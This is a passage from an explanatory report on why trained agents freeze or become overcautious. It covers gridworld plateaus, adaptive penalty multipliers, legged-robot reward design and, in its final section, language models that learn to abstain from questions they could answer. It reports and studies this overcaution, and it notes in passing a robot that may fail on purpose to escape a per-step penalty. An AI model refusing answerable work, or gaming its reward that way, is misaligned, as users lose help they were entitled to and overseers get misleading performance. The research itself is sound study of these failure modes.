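Some agents stay on a poor policy for a long time even without a hazard penalty. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earned 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by the time it took, and nothing otherwise. It learned through REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. The experiment used no critic,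 so there were no value estimates that could be too low.

In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse first learned to go up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It later learned to pass through the cheese on its way to the corner when it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. It kept each of the first two policies for a long time, then switched quickly. The researchers detected all three phases in 23 of 25 runs.

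During the first phase, the mouse would often look frozen. If it missed the cheese on the way to the corner, it would keep walking into the walls there until time ran out. Its recorded position would then stay the same, although nothing had ever penalised it for moving.

Elliott and colleagues explain the order of the phases by the complexity of the policies. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which describes how sensitive performance is to small changes in the network's weights. A low coefficient means a relatively large range of nearby weights performs almost equally well, which makes the policy simple in this sense. The estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases and rose rapidly at each transition.

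The theory behind this concerns an idealised Bayesian learner. After n episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + k ln n

where G is the regret, meaning how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible, and k is the local learning coefficient. A simple policy can therefore win at first, but a better and more complex one overtakes it once n/ln n exceeds the difference in k divided by the difference in G. With the coefficients of the first two phases and a regret difference of 0.1, this would happen after about 8,900 episodes. With a difference of 0.01, it would take about 114,000. Nobody has proved that ordinary training follows this rule, and these regret differences are only illustrations, but the mouse did move from simple policies to complex ones as the theory predicts.

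The first plateau lasted longer when the discount factor was higher. According to a formula the researchers fitted to their runs, the mouse moved on to the second phase after about 740 updates at γ = 0.97 and 990 at γ = 0.98. A lower γ makes a direct route more valuable relative to a detour, so the mouse has more to gain from improving. At the gap, however, a lower γ favours waiting. A researcher could therefore lower γ to help diagnose an idle agent, since this should prolong a freeze caused by a nearby hazard but may shorten a plateau like the mouse's.

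The mouse recovered within single runs and under a fixed reward, which none of the penalty experiments above demonstrated. But it recovered from a crude policy, not from caution, so it is not an example of a temporary overcautious phase. Its flat training curve did not indicate caution, and neither did the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues found.

The same preference for simple policies might also prolong freezing. Always waiting is probably a very simple policy, since it ignores everything the agent observes, and an agent might keep waiting for a while even after acting has become worthwhile. One could test this by adding water to the mouse's grid and training the mouse with several penalty weights, including zero. Any plateau at zero weight could not be due to the penalty, and the extra length at higher weights would show how much the penalty adds.

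## Experiments with penalties that adjust during training

A constrained training method can make an agent freeze and then recover within a single run, because it changes the penalty as it goes. After each batch of episodes it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. Each update adds to the one before, so λ acts as a running total of past violations, minus the batches in which cost stayed below the limit.

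### One cycle of the multiplier

Suppose the robot at the gap falls in 30 per cent of its attempts and never improves. Trying to cross then has a positive expected return only while λ is below 2.33. A batch has 100 episodes, the limit is 10 falls per batch, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 0.25. After each update, the robot makes 50 more attempts per batch if the expected return from trying is positive and 50 fewer if it isn't.

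| Batch | Attempts | Falls | λ after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 50 | 15 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 50 | 15 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 100 | 30 | 3.25 |

In batch 5 the robot has stopped falling, but λ is still 3.00. The running total is then 65 falls above the limit, and each idle batch subtracts only 10. After two more idle batches, λ is below 2.33 and the robot starts moving again. Batch 9 ends in the same state as batch 3, so the cycle repeats every six batches until training ends. The robot learns nothing over a cycle, even though its average of 10 falls per batch meets the limit.

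A tighter limit makes the idle stretch longer. Cost can't go below zero, so each update can lower λ by at most η times the limit, which is 0.5 in the table. With a limit of 1 fall per batch, the drop would be at most 0.05, and λ would need at least 24 idle batches instead of 3 to get from 3.50 to below 2.33. With a limit of 0, λ could never drop.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this update is a case of integral control, which corrects a system according to its accumulated past error. Integral control tends to lag. Here λ keeps rising until cost falls back to the limit, so λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after cost does. They found this pattern in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards for 1,000 steps per episode. When a four-legged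 robot had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200, cost and λ rose and fell repeatedly throughout training.

They also explained the swings mathematically, building on work from 1988. Let x be the policy's parameters, g the cost minus the limit, ∇g the direction in which cost rises fastest, and α the multiplier's learning rate. Training then follows

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

which has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the matrix A acts as friction. If there is too little friction, the policy overshoots. Adding to λ a term proportional to the current violation, with strength β, changes the friction to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, which is never less than before.

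Their full rule has three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or 0 if cost fell. K_I corresponds to η, and setting the other two strengths to 0 gives the ordinary multiplier. If the robot in the table had a proportional term with K_P = 0.1, a batch without falls would immediately lower λ by 1, and the robot would never sit idle for two batches in a row.

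Stooke and colleagues first varied K_I alone, on a task where the four-legged robot walks to a goal under a cost limit of 50. Raising K_I, so that the multiplier adjusted faster, made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered returns. In the button task, a K_I of 0.1 sent the multiplier from one extreme to the other during the first 500 updates, while a K_I of 0.001 with a proportional term held it fairly steady and kept returns high. High multipliers probably reduce returns because Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the policy's steps from growing with λ. At λ = 3.5 the reward has only 22 per cent of the weight, so a high multiplier makes the agent cautious and also slows its learning of the task.

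With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the swings became indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for any K_I below 0.1. In the button task, a K_P of 1 damped the swings in cost and return at all four limits tested, from 50 to 200. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting. It also slowed the rise in cost after the limit was raised from 10 to 35 partway through an easier task. This might be a drawback after a freeze, since an agent that resumes its task usually has to let its cost rise again.

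### Reducing the lag

An agent that starts far above its limit builds up a large total of violations before it has had much practice. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the total grows rapidly when the limit is very tight and the first policy is unsafe. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I). With w = 0.1, a violation keeps only 35 per cent of its initial influence after ten further updates.

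Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, changed the target instead. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control. The method starts with a target equal to the agent's current cost x₀ and tightens it smoothly to the limit d. If cost is level at the start, the target at time t is

r(t) = d + (x₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the target for a robot that starts at 30 falls under a limit of 10 would still be about 18 after 20 units of time. The method also estimates how much cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as changes in the policy, and corrects λ for that.

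In a task where a simulated racing car drives to a goal among hazards, 81 per cent of training episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25 with the ordinary multiplier, compared with 72 per cent with the three-term rule and 47 per cent with ADRC. Average cost was 54 with the ordinary multiplier, 49 with the three-term rule and 30 with ADRC. Removing either part of ADRC made it clearly worse, though still better than the three-term rule.

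Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the running total. Their method calculates a new λ from the latest batch and can raise it before average cost reaches the limit. They compared it with an ordinary multiplier on a simulated four-legged robot that has to run under a speed limit. Their λ changed by an average of 0.087 per update, against 0.0075 for the ordinary one, yet cost exceeded the limit in only 6.7 per cent of updates instead of 38.7 per cent. Returns were nearly equal, at 3,200 for their method and 3,206 for the ordinary multiplier. At least on this task, a multiplier can change a lot without hurting returns, and the running total looks like the bigger problem.

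### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier gives risk the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. The alternative is to train a network that gives each state s its own multiplier λ(s), but these networks have other problems.

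The penalty for a state is the multiplier λ(s) times F(s), the cost the critic predicts from that state. Suppose several falls raise the multiplier at the edge of the gap. Because the network shares weights across states, the multiplier also rises on the firm ground a few steps back, where the predicted cost is small but not zero. The robot then has a reason to stop well short of the edge. Once it stays away, new data can lower the multiplier at the edge again, even though the gap is just as dangerous. The agents of Lipton and colleagues drifted back into catastrophes in a similar way. The usual lag adds to both errors.

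The method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)F(s)², which brings the effective weight on cost to λ(s) + ρF(s). The second part disappears as soon as the predicted cost does, so it works much like a proportional term. ALaM also trains the network to match an explicit target for each state:

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

The ordinary update changes the weights to raise multipliers where there are violations, regardless of the effect on nearby states. Where the target is above 0, the first training step towards it is the same as the ordinary update, apart from a constant. The later steps help if the target stays fixed, because an accidental rise in safe states then counts as an error. ALaM takes five steps towards the target per update.

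In its strict form, the method requires a predicted cost of 0 from every starting state. Predicted cost can't be negative, so the multiplier's target would never be lower than its current value, and the multiplier could only grow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues allowed a cost of 0.1 instead, to keep policies from becoming too conservative.

The researchers tested ALaM on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps each. It gave the best combination of return and cost when averaged over the tasks. With the same underlying learner, a single multiplier and an older multiplier network both oscillated strongly. The three-term rule was steadier but often achieved lower return. In the button tasks, the researchers describe the agents trained with the three-term rule and the older network as excessively conservative. ALaM also oscillated more when they replaced the explicit target with the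 ordinary update.

Maps of the multiplier show the excess penalty most directly. In a task with a goal and obstacles, the older network gave high multipliers almost everywhere when the robot was moving fast, which had rarely happened in training. ALaM's multipliers still separated the dangerous areas from the safe ones, and the dangerous areas widened with speed because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The maps don't show whether robots stopped where the penalty was too high.

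### What low cost and low return can mean

These experiments measure return and cost, and Stooke and colleagues also plot the multiplier, but none of them measures the number of attempts or the distance covered. In Safety Gym, a robot that stands still earns almost no return, so if return dips but stays well above zero, the robot can't have frozen in every episode. It may have frozen in some episodes or moved more slowly in all of them.

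Results for a one-legged hopping robot fit overcaution quite well. Using the learning method TRPO, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recorded an average training cost of 24.4 with the three-term rule and 12.0 with ADRC, which is less than half the limit of 25. Average reward was about a quarter lower with ADRC, at 1,081 compared with 1,448. But the hazard in this task is going too fast, so the robot may have just hopped more slowly.

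A similar test with a swimming robot added noise during training to see how robust ADRC was. With moderate noise, cost fell from 20.8 to 8.0, which the paper counts in ADRC's favour. But reward also fell, from 35.7 to 16.2, and both drops could result from the robot swimming less.

Sometimes the multiplier can't be responsible for the low cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used TD3 with an ordinary multiplier to train a four-legged robot to push a box. Average cost was 0.12 under a limit of 25, and no episode went over the limit. The multiplier started at 0.001, so the first update must have brought it to 0, where it stayed. The robot had probably not learned to move well enough to get near the hazards.

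On the hardest level of Armament Burden, one of the Doom tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, the agent that Yu and colleagues trained earned 2.87 at a cost of 2.85, although the limit was 50. Human players earned 9.00. Caution can't explain much of the agent's low score, because an agent that ignored cost earned only 1.99, at a cost of 118. On the easiest level, the agent of Yu and colleagues earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while one with the three-term rule earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8, so low cost and high return can go together.

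### A falling penalty or new skill

If an agent freezes and then recovers under a multiplier, the recovery may come from the lower penalty, from new skill or from both. The value of λ when the agent resumes its task can help distinguish these. The robot in the table stops once λ passes 2.33 and starts again only when λ falls back below that value. If an agent resumes while λ is still above the level at which it stopped, something other than the penalty has changed.

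An agent can become competent while its penalty is rising. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a controller that at first followed the demand for power closely but broke its temperature limits. As the penalty multipliers grew during training, the controller learned to stay within the limits while still meeting demand when it could. The paper reports no freeze, so it offers little evidence about how agents recover from one.

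Two extra runs would separate the causes. In one, the experimenter starts from a copy of the frozen checkpoint and holds λ at its peak. In the other, they start from the recovered agent and return λ to its peak. The second run is necessary because the lower penalty may have allowed the agent to practise.

| Cause of the recovery | Frozen copy with λ held at its peak | Recovered agent with λ back at its peak |
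|---|---|---|
| Only the penalty fell | Stays idle | Stops again |
| The agent gained skill without practising the hazard | Starts to try | Keeps trying |
| The lower penalty allowed practice, which brought skill | Stays idle | Keeps trying |

For the robot in the table, the peak of 3.50 corresponds to a break-even failure rate of 22 per cent. The robot would stop again if it still fell in 30 per cent of its attempts, but if it had improved to 15 per cent, it would keep crossing, with an expected reward of +0.33 per attempt.

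If the method divides its objective by 1 + λ, a copy trained with λ held at 3.50 learns 4.5 times more slowly than it would without the division, so it needs a longer run. The critic can also cause a delay. Stooke and colleagues trained separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change quickly. A single critic that predicts reward minus penalty would still reflect the old λ for a while after λ fell, and the agent might stay idle for that reason alone.

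None of these experiments includes either run. The closest test is in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that adapt to a task from their record of earlier episodes, without further training. The researchers tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded, for each task, the highest value up to which average return stayed above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level. The adjustable multiplier peaked at 25 to 46 per cent of that value on average, mostly within the first three episodes, and then declined slowly. Holding it at its average peak would therefore probably not have stopped these agents.

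## Reports from training robots in simulation

Engineers who train walking robots have known about freezing for years, and many of their papers mention it briefly before describing the fix. Unlike gridworld experiments, these reports come from systems that mostly went on to control real machines. But few include a controlled comparison. Typically, the designers saw a robot standing still, changed the reward and published the version that worked, without saying how many runs froze or for how long. They also have little reason to keep training a motionless robot, so they rarely find out whether the freeze would have ended by itself. The reports are good evidence that freezing happens, but weak evidence about what causes it or whether it is temporary.

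### Standing as a local minimum

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to follow commands for speed and turning rate. The training took place entirely in simulation, and they then ran the finished controllers on the real robot. Low penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural movements, while high ones made the robot stand still. According to the paper, standing is already a good local minimum of the total cost when motion carries a high penalty.

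To solve this, they multiplied every cost except those for the objective itself, such as the error in velocity, by a factor k. It starts at 0.3, and each training iteration updates it by the rule

k ← k^0.997

Because k is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 moves it closer to 1. After j iterations it equals 0.3^(0.997^j):

| Iterations | Share of the full penalties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
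| 100 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 800 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

Suppose walking earns 1 more per step than standing, but a beginner's clumsy steps incur an effort penalty of 2 at full weight. Walking is then worth −1, so the robot should stand. With the penalty scaled by k = 0.3, walking is worth +0.4. Clumsy walking is better than standing until k reaches 0.5, after about 184 iterations, so the robot has that long to become more efficient. If it reduces its effort penalty to 0.6, walking is still worth +0.4 at full weight.

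Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting value of k so that the robot does not initially tend to stand still. A designer can check this by watching the first hundred iterations. This will reveal a robot that never starts walking, but k rises only from 0.30 to 0.41 in that time, so the check will miss a robot that walks at first and stops when the penalties get heavier.

ANYmal's policy set target positions for its joints, so the robot stood even before training. It would have fallen often if the policy had controlled torque directly. ANYmal may therefore have stood still because it was already standing when training began, rather than because early falls had lowered its value estimates.

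The designers also faced the opposite problem. Early in training the velocity error is large, and when the penalty for it could grow without limit, falling became more rewarding because it ended the episode. They switched to a function that levels off for large errors. Most of the later work described below uses a similar function, which can itself encourage standing still.

### Raising the penalties gradually

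Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that their robot could learn to ignore the reward for following commands and stand still, because standing still kept several penalties low at once. They scaled the penalties by a factor that rises linearly from 0 to 1.

Their reward function helps explain the problem. The robot's reward for following a command is proportional to exp(−‖e‖²), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. A robot that stands still when told to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second gets 78 per cent of the maximum reward. This falls to 37 per cent at 1 metre per second and 11 per cent at 1.5. Averaged over the full range of commands for walking and turning, standing still gets about 32 per cent. But training began with much slower commands, and when they covered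 a tenth of the full range, standing still got almost 99 per cent. Walking could then add hardly anything to the reward, so almost any penalty on effort would have outweighed the gain.

Aractingi and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, with three runs per setting. Robots that had the full penalties from the start learned more slowly than robots whose penalties increased gradually, varied more between runs and ended with a lower average reward. They kept the penalties low but followed commands poorly. Robots trained without penalties followed commands almost perfectly, so the task was learnable, although they scored very badly once the penalties counted. With or without the gradual increase, the reward function was the same by the end of training, which suggests that the heavy early penalties made the robots follow commands poorly. However, the published curves show rewards and not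 distance covered, so the robots that had full penalties from the start may have moved too slowly instead of standing still.

Another group had the gradual penalties but trained on rough ground from the start instead of only near the end. These robots also incurred low penalties and followed commands poorly. Light penalties were evidently not enough when the ground was too difficult for an untrained robot.

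More recent systems tie the penalties to the robot's performance. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. The penalty factor starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot does not fall and its average velocity error stays below 0.4 metres per second. After any other episode, the factor drops by 0.01. The paper reports that this makes training less sensitive to the exact size of each penalty.

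This rule can get a frozen robot moving again, because if the robot stops walking when the penalties get too heavy, its velocity error rises and the penalties fall. The factor responds to poor task performance, unlike a multiplier in constrained training, which responds to excess hazard cost. But the factor stops rising once the robot fails in half its episodes, so training may never reach the full penalties. Standing still also counts as success whenever the commanded speed is below 0.4 metres per second.

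*GeCCo* (2025), a controller that places a robot's feet on chosen contact points, uses a similar scheme. Its penalty scale starts at 0 and grows with the difficulty level, which rises when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than five. A new target makes the robot's current foothold wrong, which can lead to a large penalty, so *GeCCo* temporarily reduces that penalty while the foot stays where it was.

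Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, combine a gradually rising factor c with a lower limit on the reward. Leaving out small bonuses for staying upright, the reward per step is

r = max(tracking reward − c · penalties, 0)

*Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) trains a planner for the two-legged robot Cassie with the same limit, a minimum reward of zero per step, to prevent large penalties from destabilising training. Suppose standing earns 0.1 per step, while a clumsy step earns 0.5 for tracking and loses 3 in penalties. The limit reduces the gap between standing and the clumsy step from 2.6 to 0.1. The robot also can't gain by falling to escape negative rewards. But a step with a penalty of 30 now scores the same as one with a penalty of 3, so a very clumsy robot gets no extra reward for becoming less clumsy.

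### Effort and danger

Most of the penalties in these systems are for effort or poor style, not for danger. Both kinds can make a robot stand still, but they respond differently to practice. If each attempt to cross a gap also costs e in effort, trying is worth

(1 − f) − λf − e

and the break-even failure rate becomes (1 − e)/(1 + λ). With λ = 10 and e = 0.5, it drops from 9.1 to 4.5 per cent. If e is above 1, trying never pays, even for a robot that never falls. A penalty for falling alone always leaves some failure rate at which trying pays, although it may be too low to reach.

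Where a robot stops helps distinguish freezing caused by effort penalties from freezing caused by hazard penalties. Effort is penalized on flat ground as well as at the edge of a gap, so a robot that stands still everywhere is probably avoiding effort or has not learned to walk. If a robot walks up to an obstacle and stops there, the effort penalty did not keep it from walking. Hwangbo and colleagues' result is therefore mainly evidence about effort penalties, and is weaker evidence about hazard penalties than its frequent use as an example might suggest.

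A heavier effort penalty does not always make a robot freeze completely. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on power consumption and tested the robots at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second. Raising the weight from 0 to 10 cut power from 17.7 to 7.7 watts and raised the average velocity error from 0.08 to 0.20 metres per second. At a weight of 20, they no longer considered the policies good, but the error was only 0.28. A motionless robot would have had an error of 1.5, so these robots were still moving.

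Designers can also aim a penalty at the dangerous part of a movement. In *S2M-Trek* (2026), a robot with wheels on its legs carries loose balls on a plate. The reward subtracts 0.05 times the square of a ball's horizontal speed and 0.25 times its vertical speed, because vertical motion is a stronger sign that the ball is bouncing off. At half a metre per second, the penalty for vertical motion is ten times as large as the penalty for horizontal motion. This design was meant to discourage risky motion without forcing the robot to freeze.

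Removing danger penalties altogether also causes problems. When Cassie's designers left out the penalty for stepping near edges, the robot placed its feet close to stair edges and often slipped. Without the collision penalties, it learned to probe each step with its toe before climbing.

### Halting at the stepping stones

The humanoid that Chen and colleagues trained is a clearer case of avoiding danger, since it halted in front of stepping stones and beams. Its main reward for speed was

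2 · exp(−‖e‖²/σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the reward drops as the velocity error e grows. The table uses a command of 1 metre per second and σ = 0.5, the width in Bohlinger and Peters's reward. The last column adds Chen and colleagues' bonus of 1.5 for moving at between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed.

| Forward speed (m/s) | Tracking reward | Tracking reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
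| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.24 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.50 |

Without the bonus, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second adds only 0.04 to the reward per step, while speeding up from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.32. A halted robot therefore gains little by starting to move, and a robot that crosses slowly and carefully gets little more reward than one that stands still. A larger σ would increase the gain from starting to move, but it would also increase the reward for standing still, as in the Solo12 reward.

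The robot also had a lot to lose. Chen and colleagues' list of rewards includes no separate penalty for falling, but a fall usually ends the episode, and the robot then loses everything it could still have earned. Standing upright and facing the right way earns up to 3.1 per step. If a fall happens at the start of a crossing, and leaving out discounting and the smaller penalties, the break-even failure rate for crossing at 0.3 metres per second is

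1 − 3.14/3.38 ≈ 7 per cent

With the bonus, the careful robot receives a reward of 4.88 per step instead of 3.38, and the break-even rate rises to 36 per cent, so a beginner can fall far more often and still do better by trying to move. But the bonus has no effect below 0.3 times the commanded speed, so the robot must first reach that threshold through random variation in its actions.

After training, the version of the policy with full terrain information crossed the stepping stones and the balance beam in 99.9 per cent of simulated trials. Under the same assumptions, crossing with that failure rate would also score higher than halting under the old reward. Halting was therefore only a local optimum, and the robot that halted was overcautious compared with what it could have learned.

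Chen and colleagues tested several parts of their system by removing them, but they did not test the bonus this way. They say the robot never crossed without it, but give no number of runs and no training curve. The claim is plausible because the old reward function gave little reward for slow movement, though other changes made during development might also have helped the robot cross.

A more common solution is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal. Chen and colleagues could not do this for ordinary walking because their robot does not track its position. In a later stage of training, they rewarded it for reaching a target behind an obstacle. They started some episodes on the far side of the obstacle so that the robot would collect this reward before it was able to cross.

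### Waiting until the last moment

Discounting can also make a robot stand still, even if it is able to do the task. This is why the robots in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* waited before running to their targets. They had six seconds to cover one to five metres and earned their main reward only in the last second.

Suppose the robot takes 50 actions per second, needs two seconds to reach the target and loses 1 point for each step of walking. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for the walk is 63 points if the robot starts at once and 14 if it starts three seconds later. The reward at the end has the same discounted value in both cases. A robot that waits before setting off is therefore correctly maximising its discounted return, and more training would not change this behaviour.

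The designers added a stalling penalty of −1, before weighting, that applies whenever the robot moves at less than 0.1 metres per second and is more than half a metre from the target. In the example, the three-second wait saves about 49 points, so the stalling penalty has to be at least 0.63 points per step to cancel the saving. This minimum is the same for any length of wait, because the saving and the total penalty both grow in proportion to the wait.

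This penalty depends on speed in any direction, so a robot could avoid it by pacing back and forth. *GeCCo* instead ends the episode if the robot has not reached the next stage of its task within eight seconds, so pacing does not help. But ending the episode only discourages stalling if the robot would otherwise have earned positive rewards. If its rewards are mostly negative, ending early spares it further losses.

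To get the robot to start moving, the navigation system's designers also rewarded it for moving toward the target. The size of this bonus depends on direction and not on speed, so even very slow movement earns the full bonus. Training removes the bonus once the main reward reaches half its maximum, which leaves the final policy free to take detours.

The designers also found that changing the random seed could make an entire run fail, partly because the critic had difficulty predicting a reward that comes only at the end. If a robot starts to walk in a single trial of a new reward, the cause may therefore be the random seed rather than the reward.

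### The risks of each remedy

Phasing in penalties has the best support, since the Solo12 comparison agrees with the simulator experiments of Freitag and colleagues, whose agents learned the task before the full penalty applied. It leaves the final reward unchanged, so it can't help for long if standing still is the best policy under the full penalties. It also causes more falls and rougher movements early in training, which matter little in a simulator but could break a real robot.

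Rewarding progress addresses the robot's reluctance more directly, but it changes the robot's objective unless the designer later removes the bonus. In the stepping-stone example, a robot that crosses at full speed has a break-even failure rate of 38 per cent without the bonus and 52 per cent with it. With the bonus, a robot that falls in half of its crossings would therefore still get more reward by trying than by waiting. That is useful early in training, when the robot needs practice, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether a real beam is safe to cross.

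A stalling penalty, like any penalty applied at each time step, can lead a robot that can't cross to fail on purpose. The robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* may have done this. A stalling penalty is safer if the penalty for a fall is larger than the total penalty for waiting until time runs out.

Starting on easier terrain lowers the failure rate without changing the reward. Chen and colleagues trained each robot on terrain with ten levels of difficulty. A robot moved up a level if it covered enough ground while following its command, and moved down if it followed the command poorly, so a robot that halts at a hard obstacle gets easier ones to practise on. The team also placed robots at a random level in 10 per cent of resets to keep every level in use.

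The drawback is that a robot can do well on average and still have had little practice with rare dangers. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) addresses this by predicting which situations will lead to high safety costs and training more on those, without changing the reward. On a real ANYmal robot, this reduced lower-leg collisions by 63 per cent compared with a curriculum based on learning progress, with fewer collisions in each of the three matched pairs of training runs. Early in training, though, more practice in dangerous situations would mean more failures and a stronger reason to stand still, so it makes sense to concentrate on them only after the robot's failure rate in them has dropped below break-even.

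## Experiments on language models that abstain or refuse

Researchers can test a language model's caution more directly than a robot's. They can read from its outputs how likely it is to answer a question, and they can force it to answer hundreds of times without breaking anything. Several studies from 2026 did this with models trained with a penalty for wrong answers. In one run, a model stopped answering, stayed almost silent for about 6,000 updates, and then began answering again even though the reward had not changed.

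### When an answer is worth giving

The usual reward is +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering is worth

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

which is above zero only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This is the robot's break-even rule, stated as a success rate instead of a failure rate. The threshold is 50 per cent at λ = 1, 82 per cent at λ = 4.5 and 90 per cent at λ = 9. Without a penalty it is zero, so a model always gains by guessing.

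A designer can also set the penalty λ from the accuracy p that users need. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put p in the prompt and set λ = p/(1 − p), so that one model should answer more or less readily depending on the accuracy the user asks for.

Some designers give abstaining a reward other than 0. Only the differences between the three rewards matter, so the general threshold is

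(abstaining − wrong)/(correct − wrong)

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.3, a language model should answer only when it has more than a 65 per cent chance of being right.

### Abstention under a fixed reward

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, using GRPO, a method without a critic. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, here eight. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

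When the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstention soon fell to zero and the share of correct answers rose steadily. When the reward was fixed at +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the rule above with λ = 1, abstention rose rapidly early in training and the share of correct answers fell.

To find the cause, they sampled eight responses to each question and sorted the groups by the kinds of responses they contained. A group has no effect on abstention if all eight responses are of the same kind, or if none of them is an abstention. Among the remaining groups, the most common had only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group makes abstaining more likely. For example, if a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer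 has an advantage of −0.58.

If a model gets six answers to a question wrong in a row, pushing it towards abstaining on that question is usually right, because a model with at least an even chance of answering correctly would fail six times in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. But one network handles all the questions, so the push towards abstaining can spread to questions that the model could answer, or could learn to answer. Gao and colleagues argue that this happens before the model has had a chance to discover correct answers.

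The table shows results on test questions for Llama and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column is the average reward per question at λ = 1.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Llama, rewarded only for correct answers | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +0.13 |
| Llama, fixed reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 |
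| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 |
| Qwen, prompted only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| Qwen, rewarded only for correct answers | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −0.26 |
| Qwen, fixed reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +0.07 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +0.02 |

Gao and colleagues also report that the fixed reward led to 100 per cent abstention with a batch size of 64 questions per update. The 53.6 per cent in the table comes from a different training setting. The first training curves came from runs with a batch size of 128, and the table reports results after a search over batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. The paper does not give the batch size behind the table, but the 53.6 per cent can't come from a run that ended in total abstention. Each run went through 19,200 questions once, so it had at most 300 updates at a batch size of 64 and 75 at 256. The extra updates with smaller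 batches may have given the collapse into abstention more time to finish.

The table also only partly supports the claim that the fixed reward makes models too cautious. Measured by the reward it was trained on, the fixed-reward Llama did far better than the prompted model and almost as well as KARL. It was somewhat overcautious, because KARL answered an extra 13 per cent of the questions and got about 60 per cent of those right, above the 50 per cent threshold. For Qwen, only 43 per cent of KARL's extra answers were correct, so KARL's average reward was lower than that of the fixed-reward model, which abstained on 83 per cent of the questions.

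Gao and colleagues prefer KARL in both cases because they use a different score. With T, U and F as the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, it is

(1 − U)(1 − F) + UT

By this measure, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward on both Llama (66.8 versus 59.8) and Qwen (51.3 versus 26.0). Whether a model abstains too much evidently depends on how heavily errors count relative to missed answers.

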